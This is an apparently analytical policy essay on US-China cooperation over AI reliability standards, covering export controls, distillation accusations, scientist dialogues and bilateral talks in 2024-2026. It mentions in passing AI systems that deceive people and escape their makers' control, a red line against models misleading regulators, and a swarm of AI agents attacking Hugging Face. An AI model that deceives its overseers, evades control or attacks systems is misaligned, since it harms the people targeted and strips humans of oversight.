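Verification means checking a claim someone has made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The checker can often confirm the claim without learning much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory using only certified sensors with a set resolution. A partner could still hide a backdoor in the checking software and pretend to comply, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find its flaws.

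Protocols are written procedures and good practices. They rank as the safest area because they mostly record what all sides already know and nobody needs access to a rival's model to write one.

Evaluations are harder to share safely because testers try to discover something new about a model and may need to draw out its best performance. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. The instruction was useful to testers, but developers have since built it into some products. Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster, is risky because a partner can use it for other purposes.

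Bucknall and colleagues count standards as protocols, which fits a vocabulary, a reporting form or a definition of an AI incident. But under their scheme, designing a better test for agents would be evaluation, and proving that a boiler controller meets its specification would be a kind of verification. A committee that starts by writing down known methods could therefore drift into riskier work as soon as somebody asks whether a better test exists. Governments would have to judge each project by what its members do, because the word "standard" covers too many kinds of work.

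The authors based the ratings on their own judgement and deliberately left out the benefits of cooperation. They mention the seatbelt effect, that safety advances could make a system more suitable for deployment, but don't return to it when they assess protocols. A protocol can have this effect even if it contains no new knowledge. If the PLA tests its systems badly, for example, adopting a well-known procedure could make a weapon usable.

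### Whether reliability rises with capability

If the work that makes a model reliable also makes it more capable, rival states could not share that work without also strengthening each other's models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety scores and general ability go together. The paper gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 common benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the weighted sum of benchmark results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in those results. The paper then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on safety benchmarks, using a correlation in which 100 percent would mean an identical ranking.

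About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. One popular test of how well models satisfy users had a correlation of 78.7 percent, higher than the 67.5 percent average among the capability benchmarks. Scores on robustness tests with a fixed set of difficult inputs also rose strongly with capability. The link was weaker for robustness tests in which the attack adapts to the model, and for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

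A developer who builds a better model will therefore probably also get better scores on the fixed tests, even without a rival's help, so there is little to gain from keeping this kind of robustness work secret. But the correlation does not show that every safety measure improves capability. For example, software that stops an agent from deleting a database without a person's approval makes the agent safer without making it better at mathematics.

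Rabanser and colleagues studied AI agents more recently and found that reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy. Larger models were generally more robust and better calibrated, but they were often less consistent when repeating a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but carry them out in a different order. The researchers concluded that making agents dependable may require work aimed specifically at reliability.

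This finding makes the objection stronger for consistency than for robustness. If better models are not automatically more consistent, a rival has more to gain from being shown how to make them so. Sheehan's rule, which compares the safety a technique adds with the capability it adds, would favour sharing a technique for consistency, because it would do little for benchmark scores. Yet an army might prefer an agent that does the same thing every time to one that scores slightly higher in mathematics. The rule would need to include usability as well as capability.

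### What a published standard gives away

Supporters reply that a published standard gives a rival nothing it could not get anyway. Chinese engineers can buy the ISO/IEC standards on robustness, and Chinese experts sit on the committee that wrote them.

The US Commerce Department made a similar judgement when it widened its export exemption for standards work in July 2024. In *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that losing American participation in such work was a threat to national security that "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to companies on the US Entity List. The exemption covers only work on standards that are already public or that the participants intend to publish.

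The exemption covers only technology under the lightest controls, along with some encryption. It lets an American engineer explain an ordinary test method to Huawei, but not hand over the design of an advanced chip. The exemption is good evidence that American officials considered the risk of standards work acceptable. But they were mainly weighing American influence over markets and technology, and did not address whether dependable AI helps a rival's army.

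A standard can still save a rival time by showing which of many known methods experienced engineers trust. RAND accepts that China's researchers would eventually discover most of what Americans know, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. That argument is stronger for research than for international standards. The ISO/IEC subcommittee took more than three years to write its standard on formal methods for testing robustness, so a lead of a few months would have disappeared long before publication.

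### Shared danger and unequal gains

Another reply is that a malfunctioning weapon can start a war that both countries would lose. This is a strong reason to help the rival make a weapon more reliable if the rival will field it anyway. If the rival is holding the weapon back because it is unreliable, it may be safest not to help.

Rules of conduct avoid much of this problem because they do not require either side to improve the other's technology. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against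 dangerous Chinese models. These views are compatible because a promise to keep a human involved does not show China how to build a better targeting system.

The less capable side may gain most from technical exchange because it has more to learn. RAND judged in January 2025 that the United States clearly led in technical safety, and most of the authors Bresnick studied thought it led in military AI too. A government that worries about relative gains could refuse an exchange that would help its rival more, even if it would learn something useful itself.

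The imbalance varies by subject, though. China has more experience with compulsory incident reporting, and Bresnick noted that the American military appeared to face some of the same obstacles as the PLA, including difficulty building AI it can trust. Negotiators could pair subjects so that each side learns from the other. They could also keep to methods both sides already use, but would then gain less from meeting.

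### The chip rule of November 2026

American export controls limit some kinds of cooperation much more than others. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new rule took effect on data centres outside China that serve Chinese companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

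According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that export rules use for a chip's speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres linked into one system count together, and those that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

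The rule does not mention vocabularies, incident forms or test reports, and counting an agent's failures usually takes far fewer chips than the threshold. The rule would be a serious obstacle to the shared research cluster that Bucknall and colleagues discuss if Chinese companies used the cluster on a large scale. The controls also cover software and technology related to the chips, so American and Chinese engineers might need licences to design a meter for computing power together, even though Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the two easier areas.

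The same rule formally abolished the control category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. This removes one possible legal barrier to letting a foreign laboratory test a model's weights, but American companies still have commercial reasons to refuse.

Export policy also changes too quickly to be a good foundation for joint work. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had made some chip sales to China easier by replacing a presumption of licence refusal with case-by-case review. A joint project that depended on American chips could have become easier in January and harder in November, but neither change would have affected a shared definition of an AI incident.

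### Accusations of copying

The dispute over copied models bears more directly on testing. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless".

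A large reliability test looks a lot like distillation, because both involve sending a model thousands of prompts and recording the answers. The agencies advised American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. A Chinese laboratory that ran 30,000 trials on an American model could easily be flagged. It might also have trouble getting permission, since American companies restrict access to their models from China.

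The agencies also advised companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers, which could ruin a test without the tester knowing. Suppose a model fails in 1 trial in 1,000, and the company spoils 2 percent of its answers to an account it distrusts. If each spoiled answer counts as a failure, the laboratory would report about 21 failures in 1,000 trials, or about 21 times the true rate. The company could prevent this by registering the laboratory's account in advance, but it would have to trust the laboratory not to use the answers for training.

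The two sides could avoid exchanging full answers. A company could run an agreed test itself and publish the number and severity of failures, and an independent auditor could check a sample. Bucknall and colleagues also point to early experiments with secure systems that let a laboratory test a model while keeping its test data private. These methods would reduce what a copier could learn, but would make it harder for a rival to find out why a model failed.

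The accusations also weaken one argument against modest cooperation because, if they are true, Chinese companies have already learned far more from the answers of American models than they could from a shared incident form. But the accusations make cooperation politically harder, since the accused companies include the makers of the Chinese models that American officials most want to understand. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that the two governments might discuss distillation at later meetings, after building some trust.

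### From the safest work to the riskiest

The risk depends on the subject as well as on what the two sides share. A procedure for testing whether a model can attack a power grid is more sensitive than a joint test of an agent that books meetings. For any one subject, though, the risk generally rises in this order:

1. Terms are the safest thing to share. ISO and the IEC have already published definitions of reliability and robustness, and agreeing on them makes no weapon more dependable.
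2. Incident formats are almost as safe while the form is blank. A completed report can show a rival where a system is weak, so the two governments would have to decide which incidents to report and how much detail to give. They could start with civilian failures that are already public.
3. Test procedures carry little risk when they describe known ways to choose tasks and count failures. They are more sensitive if they reveal how to get the best performance from a model, or if they fill a gap in the PLA's own testing.
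4. Test data can help a developer train a model, and a model trained on the questions may get a good score without being reliable in use. Each side could publish a few sample questions and keep the rest private. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain dangerous information.
5. Joint testing can give each side access to the other's models, computers and methods, and a chance to copy or tamper with them. The risk is much lower when both sides test an open-weight model on their own computers and compare the results, since neither has to let the other in.
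6. Engineering fixes are the riskiest because they improve the system itself. A technique that keeps an agent consistent through a long task could work in a warehouse or in a military command centre, and a country that has shared it cannot take it back. Fixes that only prevent an action, such as a lock that requires a second person's approval, are safer because they do not make a weapon more accurate. Even so, American officials feared that a lock would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons closer to use.

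## Dialogues between Chinese and Western researchers

The sixth premise, that agreement on reliability can lead to agreement on harder matters, holds only if someone conveys the engineers' agreement to governments. In Ernst Haas's account of European integration, the officials of a common body did this. The United States and China have no such body. The nearest substitute is a set of meetings and joint reports between Chinese and Western AI researchers, so much depends on whether these researchers agree and whether governments act on their conclusions.

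### Experts who change what states want

In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas described how networks of experts, which he called epistemic communities, can change policy in several countries at once. Members of such a community have recognised expertise in a subject and share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Officials who face a problem they do not understand turn to these experts, and may come to see their country's interests differently as a result.

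Haas's best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean. In 1975 the countries around the sea, including Israel and several Arab states, agreed on a joint plan to clean it up. Haas found that support for the plan grew strongest where governments gave marine scientists and ecologists posts with authority. Algeria at first resisted environmental controls because it thought they would slow its development, but it changed its position after such experts gained influence there.

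A joint statement alone does not show that an epistemic community has influenced policy. Haas's method is to identify the community's members, establish what they believe, and trace what they did. The researcher then has to show that officials made a choice they would probably not have made otherwise, and that neither accident nor industry pressure explains the choice better.

Supporters of AI dialogues more often cite the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met from 1957. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Pugwash helped bring about several treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which has funded or co-hosted some of the AI dialogues and so has an interest in the comparison. Such work can take years. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came six years after the first Pugwash meeting, and the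 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fifteen.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The most prominent AI meetings of this kind are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first one. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. One of their aims was to inform talks between governments, according to the organisers' announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The US-based Safe AI Forum now runs the series.

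| Meeting | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023** | 19 | Unacceptable risks from uncontrolled AI development |
| **Beijing, March 2024** | 24 | Five red lines |
| **Venice, September 2024** | 31 | Emergency planning, proof of safety, verification |
| **Shanghai, July 2025** | 32 | AI systems that deceive people and escape control |
| **London, 2026** | All four founders and others | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

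The numbers come from the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

At Ditchley Park the signatories called for coordinated research and regulation, including registration of the most capable models and independent audits. Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed more specific limits on AI systems. They should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, unduly seek power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might do any of these things. The signatories wanted developers to show that their systems would stay within these limits, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.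 They also wanted to make access to world markets depend on whether a country's rules passed an international audit. This goes far beyond anything in the proposal to begin with reliability.

The Venice meeting discussed how to enforce the red lines. Its statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), comes closest to the proposal that rival states begin cooperating on reliability and robustness standards. The signatories asked states to treat AI safety as a field of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". They argued that tests give only a coarse picture of a model, so a developer should submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe, of the kind engineers produce for other dangerous systems.

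Parts of the Venice statement concern robustness. For example, a model should shut down safely if someone runs it in conditions its safety case did not cover. The signatories also asked for incident databases, outside audits and "mutual recognition" of national safety frameworks. But they reserved the strictest checks for models whose abilities come near a red line and thought less capable ones needed only limited testing. Everyday errors, such as an agent double-booking meetings, would therefore get little attention.

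The Shanghai signatories pointed to growing evidence that AI systems could already undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards, red lines that outsiders could verify, and an international body to coordinate standards. The London signatories focused on misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. The signatories asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on leading models and build up the capacity to evaluate them.

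Testing comes up throughout the series, mainly as a way to detect catastrophic abilities. Neither the Beijing nor the Venice statement mentions false answers or defective code. The scientists started with catastrophic risks instead of working up to harder subjects from reliability. By 2026 they had turned to cyberattacks and bioweapons, which governments were by then more willing to discuss.

This is some evidence that experts don't have to agree on reliability before they can agree on anything more sensitive. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a professor can endorse a red line without giving anything up.

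### Singapore's research priorities

Reliability gets much more attention in the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference the Singapore government hosted in April 2025. The first version had 88 signatories from 11 countries, according to China Focus. Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the second version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

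The 2026 text divides safety research into assessing risks, building reliable systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures. The part on building systems follows the order an engineer would use, from specifying what a system is for to verifying that it works as specified. One priority for agents is to develop benchmarks that narrow the gap between reliability in tests and in real use. The contributors say that doubts about reliability and security hold companies back from using agents, so better evidence would help sales as well as safety.

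A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. For each principle, the report describes the rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. This would help American and Chinese engineers see where their requirements already match.

Casper and Mindermann argue that agreeing on research priorities, and sharing much of what researchers learn, benefits everyone with little or no loss of competitive advantage. This is more plausible for the priorities than for the research itself, which could also help a rival's army. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, the problem is a lack of reasons to use those methods, which joint research would do little to provide. The consensus is explicitly not a policy document,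 and its contributors speak only for themselves.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report to review the evidence on general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

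Xiao's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) come from the report. In IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, malfunctions include both unreliability and loss of control. This grouping gives some support to the strong version of the proposal. When an agent ignores an instruction and deletes a database, the incident is both a reliability failure and a small loss of control, so engineers who study it may learn something about larger losses of control.

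Chinese scholars have taken an interest in the International AI Safety Report. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) described it for Fudan University within weeks of publication, and Xiao has proposed its three categories as a framework for the official US-China talks. The full text (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) does not list the United States among the nominating countries, which may make American officials less inclined to adopt the report's categories.

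### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the Fudan meeting

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University concerns AI in national security, so it began with high politics. China Focus counts twelve rounds since October 2019, involving nearly 40 experts. Private foundations pay for the dialogue, which continued through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. The two institutions published a glossary in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. The glossary is useful preparation for a standard but is not itself one, because it does not try to merge the two countries' definitions.

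R. David Edelman has taken part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), he discussed both countries' shared concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. These are also the subjects of the London declaration, and neither is an ordinary reliability problem.

On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. They compared how each country regulates its most advanced models and discussed international coordination. The same month Fynn Heide, who heads the forum, led a delegation to Tsinghua for a seminar with Yao. The two governments had held no official talks on AI for almost two years, so these meetings maintained some contact between the two sides. The visits produced no joint test or shared data.

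### Papers written together

Co-authored papers are a broader measure of cooperation than meetings. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American researchers and remained so in later years.

A large majority of American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author, so China can be the largest foreign partner even if joint work with it is uncommon. If 20 of every 100 papers had a foreign co-author, for example, and 8 of those 20 involved someone in China, China could be the largest partner while taking part in only 8 percent of the research. The national shares also overlap, because a paper with Chinese and British co-authors is counted once for each country.

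Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series ends before ChatGPT made AI a leading subject of rivalry and well before Trump's second term. The data show that the two research communities had strong ties before these events, but not whether those ties survived.

### Whether research outlasted the political freeze

In an essay for China Focus, Yaqi Li argues that cooperation on AI policy collapsed in 2025 while cooperation on research intensified. Li gives three reasons: both countries face the same technical risks, no established international body assesses those risks, and personal ties among researchers do not depend on any one channel. Li contrasts this with cooperation on climate, which relied on national leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term.

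The dialogues seem to have continued rather than grown. IDAIS met once in 2023, twice in 2024, and once each in 2025 and 2026. The Singapore Consensus gained contributors in its second year, but Singapore's government organised it, and most of the 13 countries involved are not rivals.

Xiao, writing from Tsinghua in September 2026, reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. Researchers worry that joining a discussion in good faith could later make it harder for them to travel, or bring political trouble to their employers. Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries, as with the meetings in London and Singapore.

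Both accounts may be right. Famous professors with private funding can keep meeting while younger researchers, who write most of the papers, lose contact. This would especially hurt a process that began with reliability, because comparing test methods depends more on working engineers than on Turing Award winners.

Private funding protects a dialogue from a change of government, but it also leaves officials free to ignore the results. Li acknowledges that the research rarely reaches policymakers. In Washington, the people who attend these dialogues mostly work apart from those who brief Congress on competition with China. Chinese researchers have closer ties to the state, which gives them more influence at home but makes foreigners less sure that they speak independently.

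### Who takes part

IDAIS has a small core of regular signatories, and the rest change a fair amount. Critics object that the same few people attend every meeting, but the lists for its first four statements contain 106 signatures from 58 people. Six people signed all four (Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two organisers), and thirty signed only one.

Members of this core group also help lead other projects. Eight of the 14 members of the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus had signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, and Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Because of this overlap, similar conclusions from these projects should not count as independent confirmation of one another.

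The same caution applies to some of the research on cooperation. Saad Siddiqui, of the Safe AI Forum, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Siddiqui also led the comparison of 44 documents that found strong agreement on reliability and, with Bucknall, Bengio and others, wrote the study of cooperation between rivals. Nothing suggests that this distorted the findings, and Siddiqui and colleagues published how they reached their judgements. But it would be useful for researchers who took no part in the dialogues to repeat the comparison.

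AI companies have little representation in IDAIS. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and people from Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun signed at least one statement. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Moonshot signed any of the first four statements. The Singapore Consensus fills much of this gap. Neither project lists anyone with a military affiliation, which is a serious limitation when the concern is that a faulty weapon might start a war, though it matters little for office software.

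Whether Chinese participants can speak freely is harder to judge. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that dialogue between scientists can make AI safety less political. That would be difficult if one side were repeating official positions. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who work for the state-linked Chinese think tank CAICT, were among the signatories of a July 2025 statement in Shanghai that treated AI systems escaping human control as an urgent problem.

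Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that later that year, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. The think tank was probably CAICT, since the translation newsletter ChinAI has featured a CAICT report on AI safety from November 2025. If so, Wei and Hu had signed something stronger than their employer's view. That suggests they were not simply speaking for CAICT, but it also means their signatures did not commit it to anything.

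Organisers can encourage frankness by keeping remarks anonymous. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, did this in December 2024 at a Singapore workshop on consensus about safety testing. More than 20 specialists from over six countries attended. Anonymity protects people who disagree with their governments, but it also prevents anyone from tracing an idea from the person who proposed it to an official document.

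### Following proposals into official texts

The scientists have had access to officials, at least in China. After the 2024 meeting in Beijing, they presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. They met senior officials again after the 2025 meeting in Shanghai. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) states that dialogues such as those at Ditchley Park and in Beijing have also informed later official negotiations. Confirming this would require finding proposals that officials took from the dialogues.

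None of the five Beijing red lines concerns who decides to use nuclear weapons, so the commitment in Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on those weapons must have had another source.

Mutual recognition is a better candidate. The Venice signatories wanted states to recognise one another's safety frameworks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that on 31 March 2026 Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, suggested exploring international recognition of evaluation results. He was speaking at the first meeting of a group he chairs, which appears to belong to TC260, the committee behind many of China's AI safety standards. The group's vice-chairs include Wei Kai and people from the police ministry's research institute and China's cybersecurity agencies. Zhou had attended the Shanghai dialogue, and two researchers from his laboratory had signed the Venice statement.

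This is close to what Peter Haas looked for, because members of the network hold positions where they can influence standards. But regulators have long recognised one another's certificates in trade and aviation, so Zhou could have had the idea without the Venice statement. He was also only making a suggestion at a meeting, and a TC260 rule on accepting foreign test results would be much stronger evidence.

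Shared wording can mislead about whether the dialogues influenced Chinese policy or the reverse. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control", a year after the Shanghai signatories had called for much the same thing. But a Chinese government committee chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua had used almost the same phrase in a set of ethical norms in September 2021, two years before the first dialogue. Xue later signed three of the IDAIS statements, and the phrase may have entered the dialogues from Chinese policy.

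The dialogues' influence on institutions is as hard to trace as their influence on wording. The signatories in Venice urged governments to fund AI safety institutes and prepare for emergencies. In early 2025, Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to those institutes at a summit in Paris, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part, and people from all three had signed in Venice. But Britain and the United States had set up institutes in 2023, so China had reason to want an equivalent whatever the scientists advised. China also produced a standard on responding to AI emergencies in late 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, but its only connection to Venice is the shared subject.

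Chinese officials did begin to pay more attention to loss of control. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was flagging it as a risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Three years of statements from the dialogues may have made officials more receptive, but a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, and an incident like that can change officials' minds on its own.

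The dialogues' influence on government can be traced much less far in the United States than in China. No serving US official is listed among the signatories of the first four IDAIS statements or the contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Li considers the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary more precise than the US government's own terminology, but finds no mechanism that would bring its definitions to NIST. He proposes appointing staff to liaise between the dialogues and the two countries' standards bodies, and recruiting more dialogue participants into government.

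Li's example of such recruitment is Jade Leung, who moved from an Oxford research centre on AI governance to become chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute. In the United States, Elham Tabassi moved from government to research. She led the work on NIST's AI risk management framework, the source of NIST's definition of reliability, and contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus while at the Brookings Institution. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing have opened official talks on AI. American officials therefore have a more direct use for what the researchers have learned.

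## Government talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

American and Chinese officials have been meeting about AI since May 2024, so we can now test the sixth premise against a short official record. If agreement on reliability leads to harder matters, reliability should appear in that record before nuclear weapons and military operations.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese team. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but the Americans had sent technical experts and the Chinese had sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. The two governments'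 public summaries fit this account. Washington reported that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing reported that it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

The choice of delegates may not have caused the trouble. China's team also included people from its science and industry ministries, and a government that wanted to complain about export controls would probably have done so whoever it sent.

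The Geneva meeting led to no second round under Biden. Yet when Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their summaries of the meeting. The two countries made this commitment on a highly sensitive military subject before they had agreed on any definition, test or incident form for AI.

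The commitment also didn't require either government to disclose anything or give anything up. The United States had already adopted the same policy on its own in 2022, and MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce the commitment, not whether to keep to it.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Official talks on AI then stopped until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April of that year, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first, but decided not to release the model publicly. It refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

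Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in a DigiChina forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, that Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as hype, or as an excuse to restrict Chinese access. By her account, they then began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyberattack tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gave China a real incentive to support an agreement on best practices.

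Mythos alarmed both governments because it could reliably find software flaws. The event that revived the talks was therefore nearly the opposite of a reliability failure.

Trump and Xi agreed to open talks when they met in Beijing in mid-May, but their governments described the agreement differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. In early September Xiao wrote that Beijing had still not published an agenda or objectives for the dialogue, and that this left the United States to shape much of what people expected from it.

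### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first round took place on 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. They were well matched in rank and role, since they also lead their countries' trade talks with each other.

After the meeting, Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He told CNBC that he wanted to start on protocols for the main risks, naming runaway agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

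At a press briefing covered in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong said that the two men had held their first dialogue on AI within the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, then in its eighth round, and that follow-up work would go through the same mechanism. The CCTV report mentions no notification system. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also placed the conversation inside the trade consultations and called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

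Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit a few days later. This time the two governments published nearly identical commitments, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both texts establish a bilateral channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026".

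The American and Chinese texts also use different names for the technology. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House statement that the two leaders had agreed on that term. The Chinese text, published a day later, still uses "AI". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term. Diplomats can easily work around the difference, but engineers might find it harder because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An incident form that used "SI" would need to define it before anyone could fill it in.

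Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments agreed on the incident channel together with a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. The channel therefore resembles the 1972 naval agreement more than a technical standard.

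### What the incident channel still lacks

By mid-November, neither government had explained how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not set a threshold for sending an alert, identify who would staff the channel or describe what would follow an alert.

The threshold matters because officials have described the channel's scope differently. In New York, Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. The Washington texts cover "incidents" without qualification, and in November Bessent spoke of serious ones. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was certainly an incident, and most people would call it serious. But it did not hit a Chinese target, so an American official applying the national security test might have decided that Beijing did not need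 to know. A Chinese official who learned of the attack from the news might then have concluded that the channel was useless.

Staffing has been a weak point of earlier channels between the two countries. During the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis phone line. The Chinese military chose not to connect the call, so better equipment would not have helped. Lim and Kok give an example from 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

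Xiao suggests starting below ministerial level, with designated contact points in the relevant agencies that could develop into something more formal. Officials who regularly discuss small matters may find it easier to call each other about a large one. The naval agreement worked partly for that reason, but Washington and Beijing have not announced any regular review of AI incidents.

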